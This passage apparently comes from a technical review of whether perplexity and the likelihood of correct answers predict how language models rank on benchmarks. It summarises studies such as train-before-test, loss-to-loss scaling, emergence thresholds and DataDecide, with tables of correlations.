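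In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) directly compared rankings of 61 models from six families. The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters and included both base and instruction-tuned models. They were tested on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. For general text, the researchers collected Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange posts and scientific papers from 2025, after every model in the study had been released. They left the Gemma models out of the perplexity comparisons because the evaluation software gave unreliable values for them.

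They first tested the models as released. They then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions before testing it on that benchmark, a method they call train-before-test. Each model got the same examples and the same number of passes through them. For the perplexity rankings, they fine-tuned the models on part of each collection of text and tested them on another part.

These are the average values of Kendall's tau:

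| Rankings compared | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark and another | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity on one collection and on another | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity and one benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Average perplexity and average benchmark score | 0.55 | 0.84 |

With the models as released, perplexity predicted the ranking on a benchmark almost as well as another benchmark did (0.48 compared with 0.52), so the low figure isn't specific to perplexity.

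The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the values for perplexity on Wikipedia articles:

| Benchmark | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 0.22 | 0.74 |
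| WiC (whether a word has the same meaning twice) | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Perplexity predicted scores fairly well on PIQA and HellaSwag, where choosing an answer is a lot like predicting ordinary text. It predicted them badly on QNLI and WiC, where the model must give a label that rarely follows such sentences in ordinary writing. Training on this kind of labeling gives a model a big advantage on those tasks, but perplexity on Wikipedia doesn't measure that advantage.

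Zhang and colleagues attribute their results to differences in training data, because some models see far more material that resembles the benchmarks than others do. Suppose model J has lower perplexity on general text than model K, but K has seen thousands of multiple-choice questions in training. K might score 65% and J 60% as released. After both have trained on the same questions, K might reach 68% and J 72%. Perplexity would then have predicted which model scored higher after this shared training, but not which scored higher as released.

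To test whether fine-tuning creates the agreement by making the models more alike, Zhang and colleagues compared perplexity before fine-tuning with benchmark results afterwards. The average tau for base models was 0.78, so perplexity was already informative before fine-tuning. This supports their explanation, but they didn't measure how much benchmark-like material each model had seen. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of learning the answer format, which Xuyang and colleagues taught on purpose, from the effects of other kinds of practice during fine-tuning.

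For instruction-tuned models, the same comparison gave a tau of only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which tends to improve benchmark scores while making general text harder for the model to predict. The range of model sizes may also have contributed. The base models include GPT-2 and Pythia models with fewer than 200 million parameters, while the smallest instruction-tuned model has about 500 million. Very weak models are easy to rank, so the base models would probably have had a higher tau even if instruction tuning had no effect on perplexity.

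Someone choosing a base model to fine-tune can measure perplexity beforehand and expect an agreement of about 0.78 across a similar range of models, but someone choosing a model to use as released can expect something closer to 0.48. Improving on that with train-before-test takes a lot of fine-tuning, since Zhang and colleagues had to produce 1,464 fine-tuned models, and some companies don't allow customers to fine-tune their models.

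### Choosing the text

The three collections gave similar rankings, but other kinds of text can give very different ones. Paloma, which measures how well models fit text from many sources, divides its text into 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums and programming languages. To test it, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, trained six 1-billion-parameter models. The models differed only in the collection of text they trained on, with the same design and tokenizer and about the same number of training tokens.

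One of these models, trained on a filtered set of web pages called C4, had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one source and 14 on those from another. The difference arose largely because the first source had kept the typesetting code for formulas, and the model's training data contained very little of that code. A model trained on different web pages had a perplexity of 21,652 on programs in a language for making music. The three models whose training data included sources other than web pages had no gaps this extreme.

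Such outliers can decide a ranking. The source with the typesetting code has seven domains. If the C4 model had a perplexity of 15 on each of the other six, its average perplexity would be about 56,000. Averaging the losses and then converting to perplexity would give 64. Neither average would help much in predicting how well the model answers questions about science.

In a preliminary analysis, Magnusson and colleagues also found that lower perplexity went with better results on some tasks and worse results on others, depending on the source of the text. This can easily happen when models have the same training budget, because training on more of one kind of text leaves less of the budget for others. They warn against simply finding domains where perplexity correlates with performance on a chosen task and then trying to lower it, since a model may improve on a domain by learning superficial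 features of its text.

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, tried something close to this, and it worked. They measured the loss of 90 public models on text from tens of thousands of websites. For each website, they calculated how closely the models' losses correlated with their errors on a benchmark. To do this, they took the difference between each pair of models' ranks by loss on the website. They added this difference to a total if the model with the higher loss also made more errors on the benchmark, and subtracted it otherwise. They used ranks because a few models with extreme losses had distorted other measures.

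They then trained new models on text from the websites with the highest totals, using a simple classifier to pick out individual pages. On all eight benchmarks, these 160-million-parameter models beat models trained on data selected by DSIR, a popular method. The new models also matched models trained with the best existing filter, which people had designed by hand. In later experiments with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 22 benchmarks, the new method beat that filter when both started from lightly filtered web text, and its lead grew with model size. When both started from heavily filtered text, they did about equally well.

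Correlations across public models could have been a coincidence of which developers used which data. The training experiments make this less likely, because models trained on the selected text improved on the benchmarks. The selected websites also differed between benchmarks, so no single text is best for measuring perplexity.

Someone could use the same calculation to choose text for ranking models, but searching so many websites will turn up some false matches. With 90 models, about 13 in every 10,000 unrelated websites would have a correlation above 0.32 by chance. The chosen text should therefore be tested on models that weren't part of the search.

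### Why the results differ

A Pearson correlation of 0.95 and a Kendall's tau of 0.48 look further apart than they are. Kendall's tau is usually the smaller number for the same data, as it was for Clarkson and Robinson. If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, a Pearson correlation of r corresponds to a tau of

τ = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

with the angle in radians. This gives 0.80 for a correlation of 0.95, and 0.76 for 0.93. For Clarkson and Robinson's correlation of 0.955 it gives 0.81, fairly close to the 0.84 they measured. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) ÷ 2, which puts all the results on one scale:

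| Comparison | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 31 models, average score in one area | 0.80 (converted) | 90% |
| 61 models as released, one benchmark | 0.48 | 74% |
| 61 models as released, average of 24 benchmarks | 0.55 | 78% |
| 61 models after fine-tuning, one benchmark | 0.74 | 87% |
| 61 models after fine-tuning, average of 24 benchmarks | 0.84 | 92% |
| Base models, perplexity before and benchmark after fine-tuning | 0.78 | 89% |

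The first row comes from Huang and colleagues, and the others come from Zhang and colleagues, who left the Gemma models out of their perplexity comparisons. Random guessing would get 50%.

Averaging scores over several benchmarks explains part of the remaining difference. A score on a single benchmark reflects luck, formatting and practice as well as general ability, and these other influences partly cancel out in an average. Averaging raised tau from 0.48 to 0.55 for the released models and from 0.74 to 0.84 after fine-tuning. But averaging can't be the main explanation, because Huang and colleagues also found strong correlations on most individual benchmarks.

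The choice of models probably matters more. Huang and colleagues left out instruction-tuned models and, for mathematics, models that had apparently seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues included both kinds, so their comparison is closer to the choice someone faces among public models. They also note that perplexity tracks average benchmark scores well among models trained on the same data, but the models they compared came from developers who used very different data.

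Zhang and colleagues also gave the models no worked examples, while Huang and colleagues included some in the prompt for many of their benchmarks. Worked examples show a model what form the answer should take, so they may have had some of the same effect as fine-tuning in the later study. Huang and colleagues also matched the text to the skill being tested, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the same three collections of text for everything from grammar to medicine.

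## Do models with the same loss have the same abilities?

Models with the same loss on general text usually do about equally well on tasks if they were trained on the same data, but often not if the data differed. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who trained their own models, which let them change one thing at a time.

### From loss on general text to loss on a task

A training recipe is the set of choices a developer makes before training, such as the data, tokenizer, network design and optimizer settings. As models trained with the same recipe get bigger or train for longer, their loss falls on both general text and tasks. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* that the two losses are related by a smooth curve, a pattern now known as loss-to-loss scaling. They measured task loss as the model's loss on the correct answer, given the question,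 which is reference likelihood with the sign flipped.

The curve is a shifted power law:

L_task ≈ K × (L_general − E_general)^κ + E_task

- L_general and L_task are the same model's losses on general text and on the task.
- E_general and E_task are the irreducible losses, which the recipe's models would approach with unlimited parameters and training text. They depend on the training data. A recipe with no code in its data has a high irreducible loss on code.
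- K sets how much extra task loss goes with a given amount of extra general loss.
- κ (kappa) sets how the curve bends.

Here is the effect of κ when E_general is 2, E_task is 1 and K is 2. The κ values are more extreme than most real ones so that the bend is visible.

| Loss on general text | Task loss if κ = 0.5 | Task loss if κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.13 |
| 2.50 | 2.41 | 1.50 |
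| 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.13 |

When κ is below 1, each further improvement on general text improves the task more than the last one did. Brandfonbrener and colleagues usually found this pattern for benchmark questions. When κ is above 1, the returns diminish, as they did when models trained on little or no code had to predict code. In both cases, the model with the lower general loss also has the lower task loss.

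Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models, with between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters, on each of six collections of text and fitted curves to the results. They then trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on each collection, using 20 times as much computation as the largest run used to fit the curves. The curves predicted the larger models' losses well, though results on benchmarks other than HellaSwag were much noisier.

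### What moves the curve?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one network design throughout. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) also varied the design and other parts of the training setup. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from their own models and public ones. Their own models used two very different designs, Llama and Mamba. Llama is a transformer, which has direct access to all the preceding text, while Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of it.

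They changed one part of the recipe at a time and measured the area between the old and new curves from 0 to 2 bits per byte of loss on the horizontal axis. Dividing the area by 2 gives the average gap between the curves.

| What changed | Area between curves | Average gap (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Network design | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Model size | 0.02 | 0.01 |
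| Optimizer settings | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Length of text per example | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Changing the data moved the curve about ten times as far as changing anything else. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the effects of tokenizer and network design as minor and those of size, length and optimizer as negligible, but their measurements don't clearly separate the two groups. They left out runs with one optimizer, plain Adam, because these generally failed to converge. In the tokenizer comparison, some public models strayed from the expected curve, perhaps because they use the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them.

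The results for individual models show why this matters for ranking. The table gives the losses of three Mamba models, each with 421 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. The last two columns give the average loss on the correct answers to five benchmarks, for Mamba and for a Llama model of nearly the same size.

| Training data | Loss on C4 | Loss on the Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Task loss, Mamba | Task loss, Llama |
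|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.17 | 4.13 | 3.31 | 4.75 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 3.70 | 2.75 | 3.32 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.66 | 4.02 | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |

On each text, the model trained on that text has the lowest perplexity. Choosing by perplexity on C4 would therefore select the C4 model, which has the highest task loss of the three. Using FineWeb-Edu instead would select the model with the lowest task loss, but only because that model happened to be trained on FineWeb-Edu.

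The average task loss also hides differences between benchmarks. The C4 model was slightly better than the FineWeb-Edu model on HellaSwag and PIQA but far worse on MMLU, where its loss was 5.04 compared with 2.14. No single perplexity measure could therefore have ranked these models correctly on every task.

Mamba and Llama models trained on the same data matched much more closely, though not exactly. The two trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on that dataset, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73.

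Perplexity is therefore a good way to compare checkpoints from the same training recipe, and a fairly good way to compare network designs or optimizer settings on the same data. It is a bad way to compare training data, which makes it risky for choosing among public models, since their developers nearly always used different data.

### Tasks that stay at chance

A lower loss on the correct answer doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. At any given training loss, the three sizes had about the same accuracy. Another 28 smaller models, trained from scratch on different amounts of text, mostly showed the same relationship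 between loss and accuracy.

On eight of the benchmarks, accuracy rose steadily as the loss fell, with Spearman correlations between −0.95 and −1.00. Each correlation covers most of a training run, so the checkpoints differ widely in quality. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

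Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Du and colleagues define emergence by loss instead of size, because a small model can outperform a large one if it is trained on more or better text. For example, LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, although it was trained with less computation.

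A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. If every model trains on the same amount of text, its loss depends on its number of parameters N roughly as

L = L∞ + (N₀ ÷ N)^α

where L∞ is the loss of an infinitely large model and N₀ and α are constants. Suppose L∞ is 1.8, N₀ is 100 million and α is 0.25. A model then needs 3.9 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2, so the ability seems to appear at that size. With more training text, a smaller model might reach it too.

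Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that emergence comes from the choice of metric. Accuracy doesn't measure progress towards the right answer, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Du and colleagues therefore repeated their test on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached about the same threshold as before. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, but before the threshold it got no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models had apparently become less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

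This is consistent with the smooth curves for task loss, because loss can fall without accuracy improving. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also report that a Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, while its loss on the correct answers kept falling along the usual curve. This can happen because the wrong answers become more likely too. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and the probabilities of the three wrong answers rise just as much, the loss on the correct answer falls by 2.3 nats and accuracy stays at 25%.

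Perplexity can't predict accuracy among models that haven't reached the threshold, because any differences in their accuracy are luck. The figure of 2.2 can't be applied to other models, since it depends on Du and colleagues' training text and tokenizer.

A benchmark may not have a single threshold. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, found that models began to improve on different questions in the same benchmark at different amounts of training computation. They grouped the questions by how small models' success rates changed with size, made forecasts only for the groups where success rates were already rising predictably, and used those forecasts to estimate the score on the whole benchmark. Their estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model had an average error of 1.55% across eight benchmarks.

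### Same loss, different accuracy

Xu and colleagues also found cases in which models with the same training loss had different accuracy. On C-Eval, smaller models sometimes beat larger ones at the same loss, whereas Du and colleagues had found no difference. On GSM8K, models trained with a constant learning rate beat models whose learning rate gradually fell, again at the same loss. (The learning rate sets how much the network changes at each step.)

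Xu and colleagues suggest that smaller models generalize better because they need more training steps to reach a given loss, and that a low learning rate encourages memorization. In both cases, the better model had probably seen more text by the time it reached the same loss. They show each effect on only one benchmark, so it's hard to know how common these exceptions are.

The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that size and learning rate made almost no difference to task loss. Two models can have the same average task loss and different accuracies. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.37 to the correct answer on each of two questions, and another assigns 0.90 on one and 0.15 on the other. Both have an average loss of 1.0. If the models sample their answers, the first will be right 37% of the time and the second 53%.

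In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found a different kind of exception, in which larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. They trained models to fill in masked words in artificial text. Because they knew exactly how the text had been generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss was close to it. They then tested what the models had learned, usually by training a simple classifier on the numbers inside the network.

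At nearly the same loss, larger models were more accurate by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on three kinds of artificial text. Accuracy also kept rising when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. In another test, Liu and colleagues deliberately trained a model to be bad at the tasks while keeping its loss low. They compared it with a normal model and with a lookup table containing the exact probabilities of the missing words:

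| Model | Loss (lowest possible: 3.196) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training meant to harm the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table predicted the text perfectly but did worst on both tasks, which involved identifying hidden grammatical categories. It contained the right probabilities but lacked the structure that a classifier could use.

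Liu and colleagues explain the differences by flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the network's parameters change slightly. Training uses small random batches of text, so the parameters keep moving even after the loss has reached its minimum. They prove that this movement tends toward flatter regions. Larger networks have more possible solutions and can reach flatter ones. In a similar comparison, the normal model was more than twice as flat as the deliberately harmed one and 5.5 points more accurate.

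This is a much bigger problem for people who plan to fine-tune a model than for people who plan to prompt it. A prompted model's answers depend only on its output probabilities, so two models with identical probabilities would give the same answers even if they worked differently inside. Liu and colleagues found these effects most clearly at the lowest possible loss, and Du and colleagues add that large language models are usually far from that point. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, perplexity predicted fairly well how base models would rank after fine-tuning. Flatness probably matters most when the losses are nearly equal.

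### Why only 39% of tasks were predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho are more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They reanalyzed an experiment in which Gadre and colleagues trained models of many sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. Performance improved predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). "Predictably" here means that performance followed a nearly straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential.

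That is a stricter test than ranking requires. They sorted the tasks into six patterns, which have different consequences for someone who only wants to know which model is better:

| Pattern | Performance as loss falls | Does lower loss mean a better model? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Follows a simple line | Yes |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then rises sharply | Yes, once the rise has begun |
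| Noisy | Improves, with a lot of scatter | Often, if the gap is large |
| Trendless | Shows no clear change | No |
| Nonmonotonic | Rises in some places and falls in others | Only in some places |
| Inverse | Gets worse | No, the reverse |

Performance on breakthrough tasks is hard to forecast from small models, but perplexity can still rank models on these tasks, so 39% underestimates how often perplexity is useful for ranking. Perplexity does fail on trendless, nonmonotonic and inverse tasks, though, and Lourie and colleagues found such tasks among well-known benchmarks.

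Some of their other results agree with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. When they measured perplexity on C4, models trained on C4 and on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve relating perplexity to HellaSwag score. When they measured it on code instead, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains code and C4 has very little, so the RedPajama models had a low loss on code that didn't help them on HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, measuring perplexity on code instead of C4 reversed which training data looked better.

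Small differences in testing also affected whether a trend appeared. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results on ten tasks with those from 200 checkpoints in a second experiment. Performance on CommonsenseQA went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved cleanly in the second experiment, which used more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but not in the second experiment, because the models in the second experiment had less varied losses. A task can therefore appear trendless simply because the models tested are too similar.

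The conflict with loss-to-loss scaling is smaller than it looks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, which can fall smoothly while accuracy follows a different pattern. The two papers also address different questions, since models with equal loss could have equal accuracy even if the curve relating loss to accuracy were too irregular to predict.

### Predicting accuracy from compute

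It's also possible to leave loss out and predict accuracy from the amount of computation used in training. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this with 130 training runs, using models with up to 17 billion parameters and 12 benchmarks. When the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed, they found that

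−ln Q = A ÷ C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, Q is accuracy after a correction for guessing: (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

For example, suppose a model gets 40% on questions with four options, and α is 0.2. Then Q is 0.2 and −ln Q is 1.61. Ten times as much compute divides 1.61 by 10^0.2, or 1.58, which gives an accuracy of 52%. Two more tenfold increases raise accuracy to 65% and then 75%.

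Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on the science benchmark SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. They also compared the formula with the usual two-step method, which predicts the loss on correct answers from compute and then predicts accuracy from that loss. In that comparison, the average error was 1.5 points for the formula and 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the two-step method's larger error to errors that build up over the two steps.

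Across these same runs, evaluation loss and the other substitutes for accuracy tested followed accuracy closely, so loss can still be a reasonable way to rank the models. The direct formula was better at forecasting.

The results differ from the 39% figure partly because Krajewski and colleagues used well-known benchmarks, included mathematics and code in their training data, and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points better than chance. The formula therefore can't forecast when a model will start to improve on a task. It also depends on the training data. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance, while eight other benchmarks still followed the formula. Compute, like perplexity, is a fair basis for comparing models only when their training data is the same.

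### Assuming that equal perplexity means equal capability

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) start from the assumption that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same perplexity. They call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and base it mainly on the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues.

An illustrative plot shows results on six multiple-choice benchmarks against loss for models trained on FineWeb-Edu. The models vary in size, training length and network design, including some designs chosen at random. On each benchmark, the results lie along a single curve, though some curves are noisy and some don't always rise as the loss falls.

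This supports the assumption, but not very strongly. The models in the paper have at most 268 million parameters, so they are probably guessing on a benchmark as hard as MMLU and would all have the same accuracy there whether or not the assumption was true. Easier benchmarks such as ARC-Easy are more informative.

The paper shows how developers can use the assumption to choose between designs. Transformers contain normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and developers once disagreed about whether to put them before or after the network's main operations. Lourie and colleagues trained hundreds of small models of each kind. They checked that both kinds had similar accuracy at the same loss on several easy benchmarks, then compared how much compute each needed to reach a given loss. Putting the layers first worked better at the sizes they tested, which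 agrees with current practice.

This reasoning works even if the curve for some task is irregular. If two designs share a curve, the one that needs less compute to reach each loss also needs less compute to reach each point on the curve, including the best one. But both designs must use the same training data, and Lourie and colleagues don't recommend the method for choosing data.

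## Does the likelihood of the correct answer predict accuracy better?

Loss on general text is a bad way to compare models trained on different data. Reference likelihood measures how likely a model finds the task's correct answers, instead of text from web pages. It helps developers choose training data, sometimes using models too small to answer the task's questions. But when researchers used it to rank finished reasoning models from different developers, it did no better than loss on web pages.

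### Turning likelihoods into answers

In multiple-choice scoring, as Biderman and colleagues describe it, the software computes each option's total log-likelihood given the question and takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer.

Choosing the option with the highest total log-likelihood favors short options. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.10, and another is four tokens with a probability of 0.40 each. The short option has the higher total, −2.30 against −3.67, but the long one has the higher average per token, −0.92 against −2.30. Some evaluators divide by bytes instead of tokens, so that the measure of length doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Others subtract the option's log-likelihood without the question, for example after just "Answer:", which penalizes phrases that are likely whatever the question is. Different rules can lead to different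 answers from the same probabilities.

The format of the question matters even more. In the cloze format, the model scores the text of each option, and the prompt doesn't list the others. In the other common format, the prompt lists all the options and the model scores only their letters. Biderman and colleagues compared the two on ARC-Challenge, where guessing gets about 25%:

| Model | Option text | Option letters |
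|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 10 points when scoring uses the text of the answers and by more than 46 when it uses their letters. The weaker models seem able to identify some of the correct answers but can't match them to letters, so researchers who experiment with small models usually score the text.

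### A likelier answer can still lose

Wrong options can become likelier along with the right one, so the loss on correct answers can fall while accuracy stays at chance. Accuracy can even get worse. Here is how one model's probabilities for a four-option question might change during training:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the best wrong option | 0.01 | 0.06 |
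| Probability of the other two together | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Log-likelihood of the right option | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Right option's share of the four | 50% | 33% |
| Brier score, if the other two are equal (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The correct option has become twice as likely, but the model now gets the question wrong. All four options can gain probability at once because the model initially put 96% of its probability on other text. A model that learns what kind of answer a question needs will also make plausible wrong answers more likely.

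Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the steps from log-likelihood to accuracy in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely a score correlated with the amount of computation used in training. On ARC-Challenge, these were the effects of each step:

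1. With the log-likelihood of the right option as the score, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75.
2. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability left the rank correlations unchanged, since it doesn't affect the order.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options cut the 90% to 40%.
4. Converting the shares to a Brier score made little difference.
5. Converting them to accuracy instead weakened the correlations further.

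The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Most of the loss in predictability occurs at the third step, the first to involve the wrong options. If the right option has a probability of 0.4, it is the most likely option when the three wrong ones have 0.2 each, but not when one of them has 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together. But among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

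These results probably overstate the problem for ranking models on a whole benchmark. Accuracy on one question can only be 0 or 1, so it can't follow any smooth quantity closely, but averaging over a thousand questions removes much of that roughness. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that changes in the wrong options don't simply cancel out in an average. They are right that averaging can't supply the missing information about those options. If one model assigns more probability to popular misconceptions than another does, its average likelihood of the correct answer won't show this.

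### Progress before accuracy leaves chance

The likelihood of the correct answer is most useful when accuracy is still at chance, as it was for the small models that Olmo 3's developers used to choose training data. Developers use small models for this because they can't afford to train a large one on every candidate dataset.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *DataDecide*. They prepared 25 datasets by mixing and filtering well-known collections of text, and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether results from the small models could be used to predict which datasets would produce the most accurate 1-billion-parameter models. Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of the 300 pairs of datasets that a prediction method puts in the right order.

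Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80% of dataset pairs correctly, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. This takes about 2% of the computation needed for the large models. None of eight methods for extrapolating from several model sizes gave better results for the same amount of computation.

Much smaller models became useful when Magnusson and colleagues replaced accuracy with the average probability of the correct answer. Decision accuracy passed 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two code benchmarks with 0.01% of the computation, enough to train a model with about 10 million parameters. Accuracy had given no useful ranking on the code benchmarks because they were too hard for the small models.

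It's less clear that the score measured knowledge of the answers. Adding up the probabilities of all the options worked about as well as using the right one alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total reflects how much text on the subject a model has been trained on. Likelihood would then be good for finding relevant training data but of limited use for telling which model makes fewer mistakes. Their results with larger models fit this explanation. As the models approached the target size, accuracy and the scores that penalize wrong options began to predict better than plain likelihood, which sometimes became less reliable with more computation.

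On two mathematics benchmarks, neither accuracy nor likelihood in small models predicted the accuracy of large ones. Likelihood in small models did predict likelihood in large ones, putting over 80% of pairs in the right order. The large models probably solved so few of the problems that their ranking by accuracy was mostly luck. In that case, likelihood might be the better measure of progress, but only results from larger models could confirm this.

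*DSDM* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) also used reference likelihood, but to select individual documents. It estimated how much each web document would raise the log-probability of a task's correct answers, then trained 125-million-parameter models on the documents with the highest estimates. On four tasks, these models gave the correct answers at least as high a log-probability as a 1.3-billion-parameter model did after training on randomly chosen text with ten times the computation. Comparing the models' accuracy led to similar conclusions.

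### Short answers and worked solutions

How well reference likelihood predicts accuracy also depends on what the reference answer looks like. Hangya and colleagues compared their two faster versions of each benchmark with the original, in which models generate their answers. They tested eight base models at several points in training. The first two columns below give the average Pearson correlation with the score from generated answers over the course of a model's training. The last two give the Spearman correlation between rankings of about five models.

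| Benchmark | Correct answer only, during training | Multiple choice, during training | Correct answer only, between models | Multiple choice, between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with reasoning steps | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GSM8K, final number only | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| SQuAD | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | −0.58 | 0.87 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| HumanEval | −0.19 | 0.86 | −0.43 | 0.70 |

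On TriviaQA, the likelihood of the correct answers fell as the models learned to answer more questions. Hangya and colleagues do not explain why. The models may have become more likely to begin with a phrase such as "The answer is", which would lower the probability of an answer such as "Norway" as the first word. The prompts contained no worked examples to show what form to use. In multiple choice, a shift towards such opening phrases would also make the wrong options less likely, so its effect would mostly cancel out when the options are compared.

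The wrong options don't have to be plausible. For the smaller models, answers borrowed from other questions worked better than plausible mistakes written by a language model, though the plausible mistakes worked slightly better for the larger models. So when the correct answers are short, adding a few wrong ones is an easy way to make likelihood a much more reliable predictor of accuracy.

On GSM8K, the likelihood of the correct answer alone was enough to predict accuracy, as long as the answer included the reasoning. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, applied the same idea to benchmarks whose answers don't contain reasoning. They had a frontier model (one of the most capable available) write out its reasoning for each question, then measured the likelihood a small model assigned to that text. This costs less than $10 per benchmark.

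They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, at 15 points in training. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the large model's accuracy explained by a curve fitted to the small model's score.

| Benchmark | Small model's accuracy | Likelihood of benchmark's own answer | Likelihood of expert's reasoning | rBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
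| GSM8K | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| MATH500 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| HumanEval | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

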